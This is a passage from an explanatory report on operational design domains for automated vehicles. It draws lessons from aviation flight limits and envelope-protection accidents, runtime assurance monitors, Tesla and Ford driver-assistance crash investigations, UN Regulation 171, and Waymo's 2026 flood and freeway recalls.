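Suppose the shuttle's two forward sensors contribute 0.8 and 0.6 in heavy rain, for a combined score of 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92. If the better one fails, the score drops to 0.6, or 65% of the original. If the makers require 50% of the original score to stop and 70% to keep driving, the shuttle is permitted to stop but not to finish its route. Finishing would require a third sensor or a better second one. In dry weather the weaker sensor might contribute 0.75, which is 79% of a combined score of 0.95, so an ODD that excludes heavy rain would not require either change.

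The overall score equals the lowest score among the necessary layers, such as sensing, computing, power and braking. If the only power supply fails, the score is zero however good the sensors are. The shuttle therefore needs a backup supply even if its makers plan only for it to stop.

In the paper's demonstration on an invented Level 4 vehicle, removing parts saved little. Moving or combining functions produced more acceptable designs, and the best design reduced lifetime cost by 5.55%. The thresholds and costs were illustrative, so the percentage does not indicate what a real manufacturer would save.

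The method also checks each direction around the vehicle separately. If the shuttle's kerb-side sensor fails, its forward sensors may still score well enough overall, but they cannot detect a cyclist between the shuttle and the kerb. To pull over after that fault, the shuttle needs a second sensor on the kerb side. Without one, it has to stop in its lane.

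## How aircraft limits are set and enforced

Aviation authorities confined aircraft to stated limits long before anyone wrote an ODD. Some airliners also have computers that keep the pilot within certain limits, much as a runtime monitor and a fallback are meant to keep a vehicle safe at the edge of its domain. Aviation therefore has decades of experience in stating and enforcing limits, including accidents in which the enforcement went wrong.

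### From design speed to cockpit marking

In the United States, Part 25 of the federal aviation rules governs the design of airliners. Before authorities certify a type, its manufacturer must set maximum take-off weights and limits on load factor, which is lift divided by weight. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also requires limits on air temperature and altitude, and restricts each aircraft to the "kinds of operation" that its category and equipment allow.

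An aircraft's maximum operating speed must be set well below its "design dive speed", which engineers use to calculate the structure's strength. For the Airbus A330, the maximum operating speed is 330 knots or, at high altitude, Mach 0.86 (86% of the speed of sound).

*Design airspeeds*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, gives manufacturers two ways to set the margin. They can make the dive speed at least 25% higher than the design cruising speed, but for a cruising speed of Mach 0.86 that would mean designing an airliner for Mach 1.075. Or they can justify a smaller margin by calculating how much speed the aircraft gains in a standard upset, in which it flies for 20 seconds along a path 7.5° below its original one and then pulls up at 1.5 g. If thrust and drag stayed in balance during the descent, gravity would add

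9.81 × sin 7.5° × 20 ≈ 26 m/s

or about 50 knots. The margin must also cover gusts, instrument errors and differences between individual aircraft. At high altitude it is normally at least Mach 0.07. A manufacturer can reduce it by analysis, taking account of automatic systems, but never below 0.05. With the normal margin, the A330's limit passes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Mach number |
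|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers design the structure for the dive speed | At least 0.93 |
| Flight test | Test pilots fly faster than airline crews may, and check that the aircraft recovers | Above 0.86 |
| Certification | The authority approves the operating limit | 0.86 |
| Flight manual | The manufacturer publishes the limit | 0.86 |
| Cockpit | A red and black strip on the speed display marks the limit | 0.86 |

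EASA's *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* (2003) and the American rules both require a gap between the operating limit and the dive speed large enough to make accidentally exceeding the dive speed "highly improbable". The manual must state that crews may not deliberately exceed the operating limit. Part 91, which governs flying rather than design, makes this binding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements* (2022), nobody may operate a civil aircraft without complying with the limitations in its manual, markings and placards.

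Because of the margin, slightly exceeding a limit is rarely dangerous. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that the effects of high Mach numbers build up gradually, so flying a few hundredths above the limit does not reduce the pilot's margin of control. The example shuttle's rain limit has no such margin, since 10 mm per hour is the heaviest rain in which its makers can support their safety claim. If they followed aviation practice, they would show that the shuttle drives safely in 12 mm per hour and still publish a limit of 10.

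### Flight envelope protection

The flight envelope is the range of speeds, load factors and attitudes within which an aircraft can fly safely. A pilot can leave it by raising the nose too far. This increases the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, until the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

In an A330, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to rules called control laws. Under "normal law", the computers hold the angle of attack below the stalling angle even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. If the engines cannot sustain level flight at that angle, the aircraft descends without stalling. The computers also limit the load factor to 2.5 g with the flaps up, and the bank angle to 67°. The load factor and bank limits match because a level turn at 67° requires 1 / cos 67° ≈ 2.6 g.

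Each protection needs reliable data and working computers. After certain failures, the system changes to "alternate law" and, if more parts fail, to "direct law":

| | Normal law | Alternate law | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling the stick commands | A load factor | A load factor | An elevator position |
| Angle of attack | Limited | Stall warning only | Stall warning only |
| Load factor | Limited | Limited | Not limited |
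| Bank angle | Limited | Not limited in the version called alternate 2 | Not limited |

When an A330 loses protections in this way, the maximum speed shown on its cockpit display also drops from Mach 0.86 to 0.82. This is a working example of the restricted domains that Colwell and colleagues proposed for damaged road vehicles, except that Airbus worked out the new limit in advance and the pilots have to stay below it.

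Boeing instead designed its 777 so that a pilot can exceed the bank and stall limits by applying enough force to the controls. If the pilot banks beyond about 35°, the computers push back through the control wheel, and they return the aircraft to a shallower bank if the pilot lets go. Near a stall, the control column becomes harder to pull.

Airbus's hard limits are most useful when a crew has no time to fly precisely. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull the stick fully back and get close to the greatest climb the wing can produce, without having to judge where the stall begins. Hard limits can also affect how strong an aircraft must be. A working group's report to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposes clearer conditions under which manufacturers may design for lower dive speeds if pilots cannot override the protection. The proposal includes a steeper 15° upset and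 requirements for failures of the protection, because a structure designed for lower speeds would depend on the software.

The argument for an override is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew pulled out at about 5 g, twice the aircraft's design limit of 2.5 g. The manoeuvre bent the wings permanently, but the aircraft landed and everyone survived. A computer that enforced that limit might have prevented the recovery, although one that prevented stalls and extreme bank angles might have prevented the fall. An override is also useful when the computers are wrong about what the aircraft is doing.

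### Air France 447: losing the protections

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board when its airspeed readings became unreliable. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigation authority BEA, explains how the aircraft's computers responded.

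The flight control computers normally use the median of three airspeeds. If one differs too much from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much, the computers reject them too and change to alternate law. They also change to alternate law if the airspeed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. This check can detect a fault even when several probes ice up together and give the same false speed.

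On Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft changed to alternate law. The pilot at the controls raised the nose sharply, and in less than a minute the aircraft had left its flight envelope. It stalled and hit the Atlantic 4 minutes 23 seconds after the displayed speeds became unreliable, killing everyone on board. The speeds had been wrong for about a minute at most, but the aircraft remained in alternate law until it crashed.

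The angle-of-attack sensors had not failed, but the stall warning also depended on airspeed. If all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, the computers treated the angles of attack as invalid and switched the warning off. Engineers had included this rule to prevent false alarms, because the sensors need enough airflow to give a reliable reading. Deep in the stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. On at least two occasions he responded by wrongly raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

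The computers could no longer determine whether the wing was stalled, but the crew heard no alarm, just as in normal flight. As with the shuttle's failed visibility sensor, the system should not have treated "unknown" as "safe". It could, for instance, have kept the last alarm on until there was good evidence that the danger had passed.

Pilot training and cockpit design also contributed. The copilots had no training in flying the A330 by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, and no cockpit message clearly showed that the speeds disagreed. At Mach 0.8 in cruise, the angle of attack is only about 1.5° below the level that triggers the stall warning, so a clumsy correction could easily trigger it. BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false. As with a sudden handover in a Level 3 car, the automation returned control to the pilots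 when flying had just become unusually difficult.

BEA also found that the icing conditions used to certify the probes did not represent those aircraft meet at high altitude. Most reported cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise had occurred outside the conditions defined in the certification rules. The probes on Flight 447 had passed requirements stricter than the official standard. A manufacturer can meet every stated condition and still be unprepared if the authority has described the weather incorrectly.

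### Qantas 72: a protection that acted on false data

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched down. The dive injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously, and threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced the dive to the system that protects the aircraft from stalling.

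The A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors. Its computers used the average of sensors 1 and 2 instead of the median of all three, for a sensible reason. Sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage, so when the aircraft flies slightly sideways both can be wrong by a similar amount and outvote sensor 1. Airbus's engineers added checks to catch a faulty reading:

- If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
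- If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected the unit supplying that reading for the rest of the flight.

These checks had a gap. When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the next average without first comparing it with the third sensor. A false reading that lasted less than a second could therefore start the delay, and a second false reading could get through if it was present when the delay ended. This happened when a data unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, from sensor 1. In Airbus's reconstruction, the computers averaged a false 50.6° with a correct 2.3°:

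(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26°

The median would have stayed near 2.3°. At 26° the wing would have been stalled, so the stall protection moved the elevators by 4° to lower the nose. A separate function, which counteracts a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not affect the aircraft's pitch with their sidesticks.

Redundant computers did not prevent the dive. Each computer had two channels that checked each other, and separate teams had written their software, but both teams had worked from the same specification and so programmed the same gap. The ATSB knew of no other such dive in more than 28 million flight hours, so ordinary flying was unlikely to reveal the gap. That rate met the certification requirement for a failure of this severity, but Airbus still redesigned the algorithm.

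On Flight 447 the computers withdrew a protection that might have prevented the stall, while on Qantas 72 they kept one that caused a dive. Stricter checks on sensor data reduce false interventions but remove the protection more often. Designers could correct some faults without accepting either more false interventions or less protection. These included a warning on Flight 447 that stopped sounding in a deep stall and a delay on Qantas 72 that ended without a check. Limits that the pilot can override also depend on good data. In 2005 a Boeing 777 off Western Australia pitched up without a command from its crew after its software accepted readings from a faulty accelerometer as valid.

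False angle-of-attack data also contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The software involved, MCAS, pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser. Boeing added it so that, with the flaps up, a pilot would have to pull steadily harder to reach a higher angle of attack, as certification rules require. Unlike envelope protection, which holds an aircraft within a defined limit, MCAS set no maximum angle, and a pilot could still stall the aircraft. The original version relied on one sensor at a time and could act again after the pilots had corrected it. Pilots could oppose it with the trim switches or cut power to the stabiliser motor, but pulling back on the column did not stop it, although that would have stopped other automatic trim. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors, acts only once for each high angle of attack, and never moves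 the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot counter it with the column.

### Runtime assurance: a simple system guarding a complex one

The A330's protections are part of the flight control software, which Airbus had to verify as a whole. Engineers cannot do this for some newer software, such as an autopilot that learns as it flies. *Runtime assurance* confines such software with a simpler system that engineers can verify. The standards body ASTM International published a runtime assurance method for unmanned aircraft in 2017, and its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) extended the method to aircraft systems in general.

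Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, who worked on the second edition, trace the idea to the "simplex architecture" of the 1990s, which used a simple, well-tested controller to protect a system run by a more capable one. The standard's version works as follows:

1. The "complex function", such as the learned autopilot, flies the aircraft.
2. An input manager checks incoming data before the safety system uses them.
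3. A safety monitor checks whether the aircraft, or the complex function's output, is within set bounds.
4. If not, a switch transfers control to a "recovery function", which keeps the aircraft in a safe state.

The monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the standard of assurance that the complex function's task would normally require, but the complex function need not. The complex function's makers can therefore use parts from other industries or update the autopilot later with much less recertification.

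The monitor has to switch early enough for the recovery to work. Suppose a drone must not cross a boundary. It flies towards the boundary at 20 m/s, needs one second to detect the problem and switch, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It will travel

20 × 1 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 70 m

before it stops, so the monitor must act at least 70 m from the boundary, plus an allowance for error in the drone's position. The German Aerospace Center applied the method to a cargo drone that ends its flight if it breaches its permitted area, before it can fly over a populated one.

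Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a rule that ODD drafters could adopt directly. Developers list every condition in which they want the complex function to operate. For each condition, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must build it or prohibit operation in that condition. The permitted domain therefore depends on what the monitors and recovery functions can handle, however well the complex function performs.

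*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, a 2020 presentation by the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, argues that its architecture keeps any surprising behavior by a learned component from affecting safety. That is true only if the monitor receives correct data and the bounds describe everything that matters. For example, a verified monitor with the A330's angle-of-attack algorithm would have worked as specified and still triggered the dive.

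### How far the comparison holds

Runtime assurance would suit the shuttle's speed limit well. A simple monitor could compare the wheel speed with 40 km/h and apply the brakes if it is higher, and engineers could verify that monitor completely. They could not build such a simple monitor for closed lanes, because recognising a closed lane requires interpreting cones, signs, parked lorries and a worker's hand signals, probably with a learned model. The monitor would then be about as hard to verify as the driving software it checks.

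Envelope protection also works because the computers can change the quantity they limit. If the angle of attack is too high, they lower the nose to reduce it. The shuttle can also reduce its speed, but it can't reduce the rain from 12 mm per hour to 10. For most ODD attributes, the shuttle can only avoid the condition or respond to it. An ODD therefore needs a fallback, while an aircraft that exceeds its speed limit may need only a correction.

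Safety margins are also harder to transfer from aircraft to automated driving. The effects of speed and load factor on an airframe usually change smoothly enough for engineers to test some points and calculate what happens between them. They can do something similar with rain, although a camera's performance may change less predictably than a wing's. Lane closures, however, have no scale on which one is 10% beyond another. Developers can test a wide variety of closures and look for the kinds that cause trouble, but they cannot prove a safe margin for the whole category by testing one extreme case.

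Aviation also limits the surroundings in which an aircraft may fly. An aircraft's kinds-of-operation limits can determine whether it may fly at night or in known icing, and they resemble an ODD much more closely than a maximum speed does. Aviation relies largely on people to enforce them. Dispatchers read forecasts, and pilots study the radar and decide whether to turn back. A driverless vehicle has to make many of those judgments itself. Even trained crews can get them wrong. About two minutes before Flight 447's airspeed readings failed, its crew turned 12° to the left, probably to avoid clouds on the weather radar, but the aircraft still met the ice crystals.

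## Keeping drivers from using a system outside its domain

Makers of Level 2 driver assistance, which a human must supervise, have often left drivers to decide where to use it, whereas airlines rely on trained crews and dispatchers to keep aircraft out of unsuitable weather. The makers describe suitable roads in the owner's manual, but the driver can switch the system on elsewhere, so an ODD of this kind limits only what the maker promises.

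The best-documented cases are crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with a lane-keeping function called Autosteer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated several of these crashes. It can only recommend changes, while the road safety regulator, NHTSA, can order recalls.

### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot hit a lorry turning left across its path, and the Tesla's driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes between "soft constraints" on Autopilot, which were instructions to the driver, and "hard constraints", which the car imposed.

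In the manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, which traffic joins and leaves by ramps. The restriction mattered because Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing vehicles, which a limited-access road should not have. The highway at Williston had a central reservation but also had junctions.

The car itself required a fastened seat belt and visible lane markings. It also used satellite positioning, map data and speed signs read by its camera to classify each road, but only to set a maximum speed. Earlier in the trip, on a two-lane road with no central divider, it allowed 5 mph above the speed limit. It classed the highway where the crash happened as "preferred" and would have allowed 90 mph there. Tesla could therefore have used equipment already in the car to block Autopilot on many unsuitable roads.

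Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel, six of which escalated to a chime. The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it said resulted from overreliance on automation. It found that Autopilot's design contributed by allowing the car driver to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system against Tesla's guidance.

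In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo add safeguards to limit the use of their Level 2 systems to "those conditions for which they were designed". It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that the companies had done so.

The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said five of the makers had responded by February 2020, but Tesla had not. Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020) describes board members' frustration that month with both Tesla and NHTSA. NHTSA maintained that every vehicle on sale requires a human driver to stay in control at all times.

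### Mountain View, 2018, and Delray Beach, 2019

The second crash was on a freeway in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the main lanes and a ramp, where it hit a barrier at about 71 mph. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) recounts that the driver, who died, had been playing a game on his phone. The board blamed Autopilot's limitations and the driver's distraction, and found that the car's ineffective driver monitoring had contributed.

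A freeway is a limited-access road, so this car was on the kind of road Tesla recommended, and blocking Autopilot elsewhere would not have prevented the crash. The NTSB responded by asking NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring.

The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, was much more like the one in Williston. On 1 March 2019, a Model 3 travelling at 69 mph hit a lorry that was crossing the highway from a private driveway, and the car's driver died. The highway was not a limited-access road, since a private driveway opened onto it, but the car let him engage Autopilot there. He did so about ten seconds before the impact. Tesla's logs showed that he took his hands off the wheel immediately after engaging it, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB*.

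Ten seconds is too short for most hands-off warnings to help. Even after Tesla shortened the delay following the Williston crash, the first warning at such speeds came after two or three minutes. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that highway, the driver would at least have had to keep steering. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* lists Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to its design conditions as a contributing cause, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a way to verify such restrictions.

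### Who decides where the system is suitable

Tesla argued that ODD limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable. J3016 partly supports this, since it gives Level 2 features an ODD but leaves the driver to judge where they are suitable. After the Delray Beach crash, Tesla also said that attentive drivers who used Autopilot properly were safer than drivers without it. An attentive driver at Williston would have had time to brake for the lorry. On this view, restricting the system by road type takes assistance away from careful drivers because others misuse it.

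The NTSB replied that an ODD is just as important at Level 2, since these systems have more limitations than those at higher levels. It cited research showing that people are poor at passively monitoring automation and often don't understand what it can do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, had also argued that driving automation should enforce its own ODD instead of relying on users.

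Tesla's argument depends on drivers knowing the system's limits when they switch it on and staying attentive afterwards, and neither is a safe assumption. In a survey of owners of three makers' systems, which the NTSB cites, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%. Some limits are also missing from the manual. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control in its Mustang Mach-E not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, but did not state this in the owner's manual.

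The NTSB has the better argument about road type, because a car can determine that from a map. Tesla's argument is stronger for conditions that a car can't recognise reliably, such as a police officer directing traffic, because the driver may be the only one able to notice them.

### The 2023 recall and its sequel

In December 2023, after an investigation by NHTSA, Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on US roads. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention when Autosteer was used off controlled-access highways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. The update did not restrict Autosteer to those highways, so it fell short of what the NTSB had recommended in 2017.

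NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in April 2024. Updated cars had continued to crash, and drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA's later investigations concern Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, which also handles traffic signals. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes two of them. One, which began in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and more than 50 reports of traffic violations. NHTSA escalated the other, covering 3.2 million cars, in March 2026 because the system may fail to detect poor visibility or warn the driver about it. The system has to detect this edge of its domain while driving, because a map cannot show it.

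Drivers are still misusing the systems. In September 2026 a member of Congress, Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked the government to act after NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths, based on partly redacted federal records. A system that was engaged during a crash did not necessarily cause it. Makers state on NHTSA's reporting form whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, but they can request that the answer stay confidential, so outsiders often can't tell whether enforcing the ODD would have made a difference.

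### Ways of enforcing a limit

Makers can combine several methods, each of which makes the system less available:

| Method | How it works | What it misses | Cost in availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map-based limit | The system works only on roads that the maker has mapped and approved | Temporary changes, such as roadworks | Suitable roads that are not yet on the map |
| Road-type detection | The car classifies the road from its position, map data and signs | Junctions on a road whose class is too broad | Suitable roads that the car classifies wrongly |
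| Refusal to engage | The car checks its conditions when the driver switches the system on | Changes later in the trip, unless the car keeps checking | Trips on which a sensor wrongly reports a problem |
| Driver monitoring | The car warns an inattentive driver, then slows down or locks the system | An attentive driver on an unsuitable road | False alarms and lockouts |

Suppose a driver covers 10,000 km a year on roads with lane markings, including 4,000 km on motorways, and the maker designed the system for motorways only. Without enforcement, the driver can use it for 6,000 km outside its ODD. Now suppose a map-based limit recognises 90% of the motorway distance and mistakes 1% of the distance on other roads for motorway. Use outside the ODD falls to at most 60 km, and the driver loses 400 km of legitimate use. The driver will probably notice a much larger loss, because the system used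 to work on all 10,000 km. This gives makers a commercial reason to state the limit in the manual without enforcing it.

The hands-free mode of Ford's BlueCruise system works only at up to 80 mph and on "Blue Zones", which are limited-access highways that Ford has mapped in detail. The NTSB praised this map-based restriction because it does not depend on drivers' compliance. But if the driver keeps a hand on the wheel, BlueCruise works on most roads with suitable lane markings and at up to 113 mph, a speed the board called "clearly excessive".

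### Crashes inside a mapped limit

In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Both cars were travelling at more than 70 mph on roads where Ford permitted the mode. Ford had enforced the geographical limit but allowed hands-free driving at speeds too high for cruise control, one of the system's main functions, to respond to a foreseeable hazard such as a stationary vehicle.

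Ford's system monitored the driver with a camera. It issued an alert after the driver had looked away from the road for 5 seconds, but a forward glance of only 0.2 seconds could reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance ahead for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, with eyes off the road 96% of the time. In the last 5 seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver glanced ahead three times, for a total of 1 second. Before the Philadelphia crash, the driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position, the camera system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

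Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, has better criteria. It looks for a warning after 3 seconds of looking away, or after a total of 10 seconds within any 30, and the count resets only when the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so he would have exceeded the 10-second limit.

The Philadelphia car was also travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. BlueCruise had an optional function that adjusted the car's speed to the posted limit, but even with it on, a driver could choose to exceed the limit by 20 mph. The NTSB recommended that Ford improve its driver monitoring and set tighter speed tolerances. Ford promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration", according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*. The board also asked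 the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 systems, since the department's policies on automated vehicles address only Levels 3 to 5.

### System boundaries in UN Regulation No. 171

Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations have a more specific rule. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect in September 2024, covers "driver control assistance systems", its term for Level 2. It uses the term "system boundaries" for these systems and reserves "operational design domain" for higher levels of automation. System boundaries are the verifiable or measurable limits within which the maker designed the system to assist, plus any conditions that affect its ability to work as intended. Including those conditions makes the term broader than J3016's ODD. For example, crossing traffic that a system cannot detect would seem to count as a boundary condition even if the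 maker never excluded it.

The maker must describe the boundaries to the approval authority and identify those that the system can detect. When the system detects that it is approaching a boundary, it must inform the driver in good time. If it detects that it has crossed one, it must notify the driver immediately, withdraw its assistance in a controllable way and go into stand-by. The maker must also prevent the system from switching rapidly on and off, for example with hysteresis.

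However, the UNECE text only requires the system to "aim to" detect its boundaries, a phrase it uses for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. If a system can't detect a declared boundary, the maker must document this limitation and justify to the authority why it doesn't make the system unsafe. The maker must also describe what happens if the system remains active beyond a boundary.

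This is more realistic than a rule that assumes perfect detection, but a maker could still use Tesla's argument, that the driver is supposed to be watching, to justify almost any undetectable boundary. The regulation partly addresses this. It recognises that drivers supervise less as they come to trust a system, and that monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but not a wandering mind, so it requires effective measures against reasonably foreseeable misuse and a safe stop if the driver does not respond to warnings. It also bars the driver from setting a default speed above the detected limit, which Ford's 20 mph tolerance allowed.

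If a system cannot detect a condition outside its domain, an authority should ask for evidence that drivers notice the condition and respond in time. For a system that cannot recognise standing water, for example, the maker could test whether ordinary drivers who have used the system for an hour still slow down for a flooded lane. If a map or an existing sensor could detect the boundary, the authority should first ask why the maker has not used that map or sensor.

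## Changing the domain after deployment

Enforcing a limit helps only if the limit is set correctly, and makers often discover after launch that one is wrong. They may have to narrow the ODD within hours of an incident or want to widen it to serve more passengers.

### Why an ODD needs revising

Drafters sometimes leave out an attribute, such as the sun's angle in the shuttle's ODD. If glare from a wet road makes the shuttle brake late for cyclists twice in December, its makers could exclude streets facing the sun when the road is wet and the sun is less than 10° above the horizon.

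The world can also change while the text of the ODD stays the same. The shuttle's ODD permits any person, vehicle or animal that ordinarily appears on its streets. If a company brings 500 hire scooters to the town in spring, they will be ordinary by summer, and the ODD will then permit them even though the training images contain no scooters. Engineers call this gradual change drift. The makers can look for it by comparing each month's weather and mix of road users with those in their tests.

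Or the operator may want to grow. The council might ask for a service on Saturdays, when the market closes a lane.

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part has failed. It sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. For the shuttle, the four groups might include:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
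|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crossing in light rain, which the makers have tested | Standing water, whose depth the sensors cannot measure |
| Unknown | Thin smoke that happens not to affect the sensors | Low sun on a wet road, before anyone noticed the late braking |

The standard's aim is to reduce known and unknown unsafe situations until the remaining risk is acceptable. Makers can deal with a known unsafe situation by improving the system or excluding the situation from the ODD. Before they can do either for an unknown one, they have to find it through analysis, testing or reports from service. The Good–Turing estimate can indicate how often new kinds of situation will turn up, but not how many of them will be unsafe. Drift and expansion both add unknown situations, so makers have to keep searching after launch.

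### Waymo and the flooded roads

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, narrowed its operating limits several times in 2026. It owns its cars, so it can change their software or permitted roads without bringing them to a workshop. It must still report safety defects to NHTSA as recalls, and its filings give the date of each change.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. Waymo decided to recall them four days later. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) still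 listed the permanent remedy as under development.

The car had detected the water, so a better sensor alone might not have helped. The defect was in how the car responded to the water, and it occurred only on faster roads.

The interim limits failed a month later. On 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and several Waymo cars got stuck. Waymo told the city's newspaper, AJC (2026), that the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. The company uses these alerts as one of several inputs. One passenger said her car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main.

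Waymo halted service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The suspension in Atlanta lasted a week. According to a later article in AJC (2026), Waymo said one car there needed recovery and floodwater delayed "a handful" of others.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeways followed an expansion. It began offering freeway rides in November 2025, and within a year it had restricted freeway driving three times:

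| Date | What happened | Where the cars could drive |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Waymo opens freeway rides to some passengers | Freeways around San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles |
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | In six events in Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
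| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software on all its driverless cars | Freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June |
| 29 July | Waymo reopens freeway rides to the public | Phoenix first, with other cities to follow |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eight closed-lane incidents occur by 6 November and three more on 9 November | California bans driverless Waymo cars from its freeways on 11 November |
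| 17 November | Waymo confirms a pause in its other markets | No driverless freeway rides anywhere |

Waymo explained the spring incidents in its filing for the first freeway recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In Phoenix the cars had not recognised the closures. In the Bay Area they had driven between the cones, either because they failed to recognise the construction zone or because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The new software improved recognition, changed the priorities and slowed the car when it detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote workers help more when a car entered one.

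The company then added construction zones back to its operating domain. In July it announced that it was resuming freeway driving across its whole service area, "including areas with construction", according to Gizmodo. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* describes the gradual return, which began in Phoenix.

The problem recurred on 5 November, when three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard". In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson said the incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions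 that followed 18 May.

On 19 November Waymo filed another recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company was keeping its cars off freeways as an interim remedy while it worked on a permanent one. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), California will lift its ban only when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their ODD. The DMV has set no date. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel and continues its ordinary service on surface streets.

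### When narrowing the ODD works

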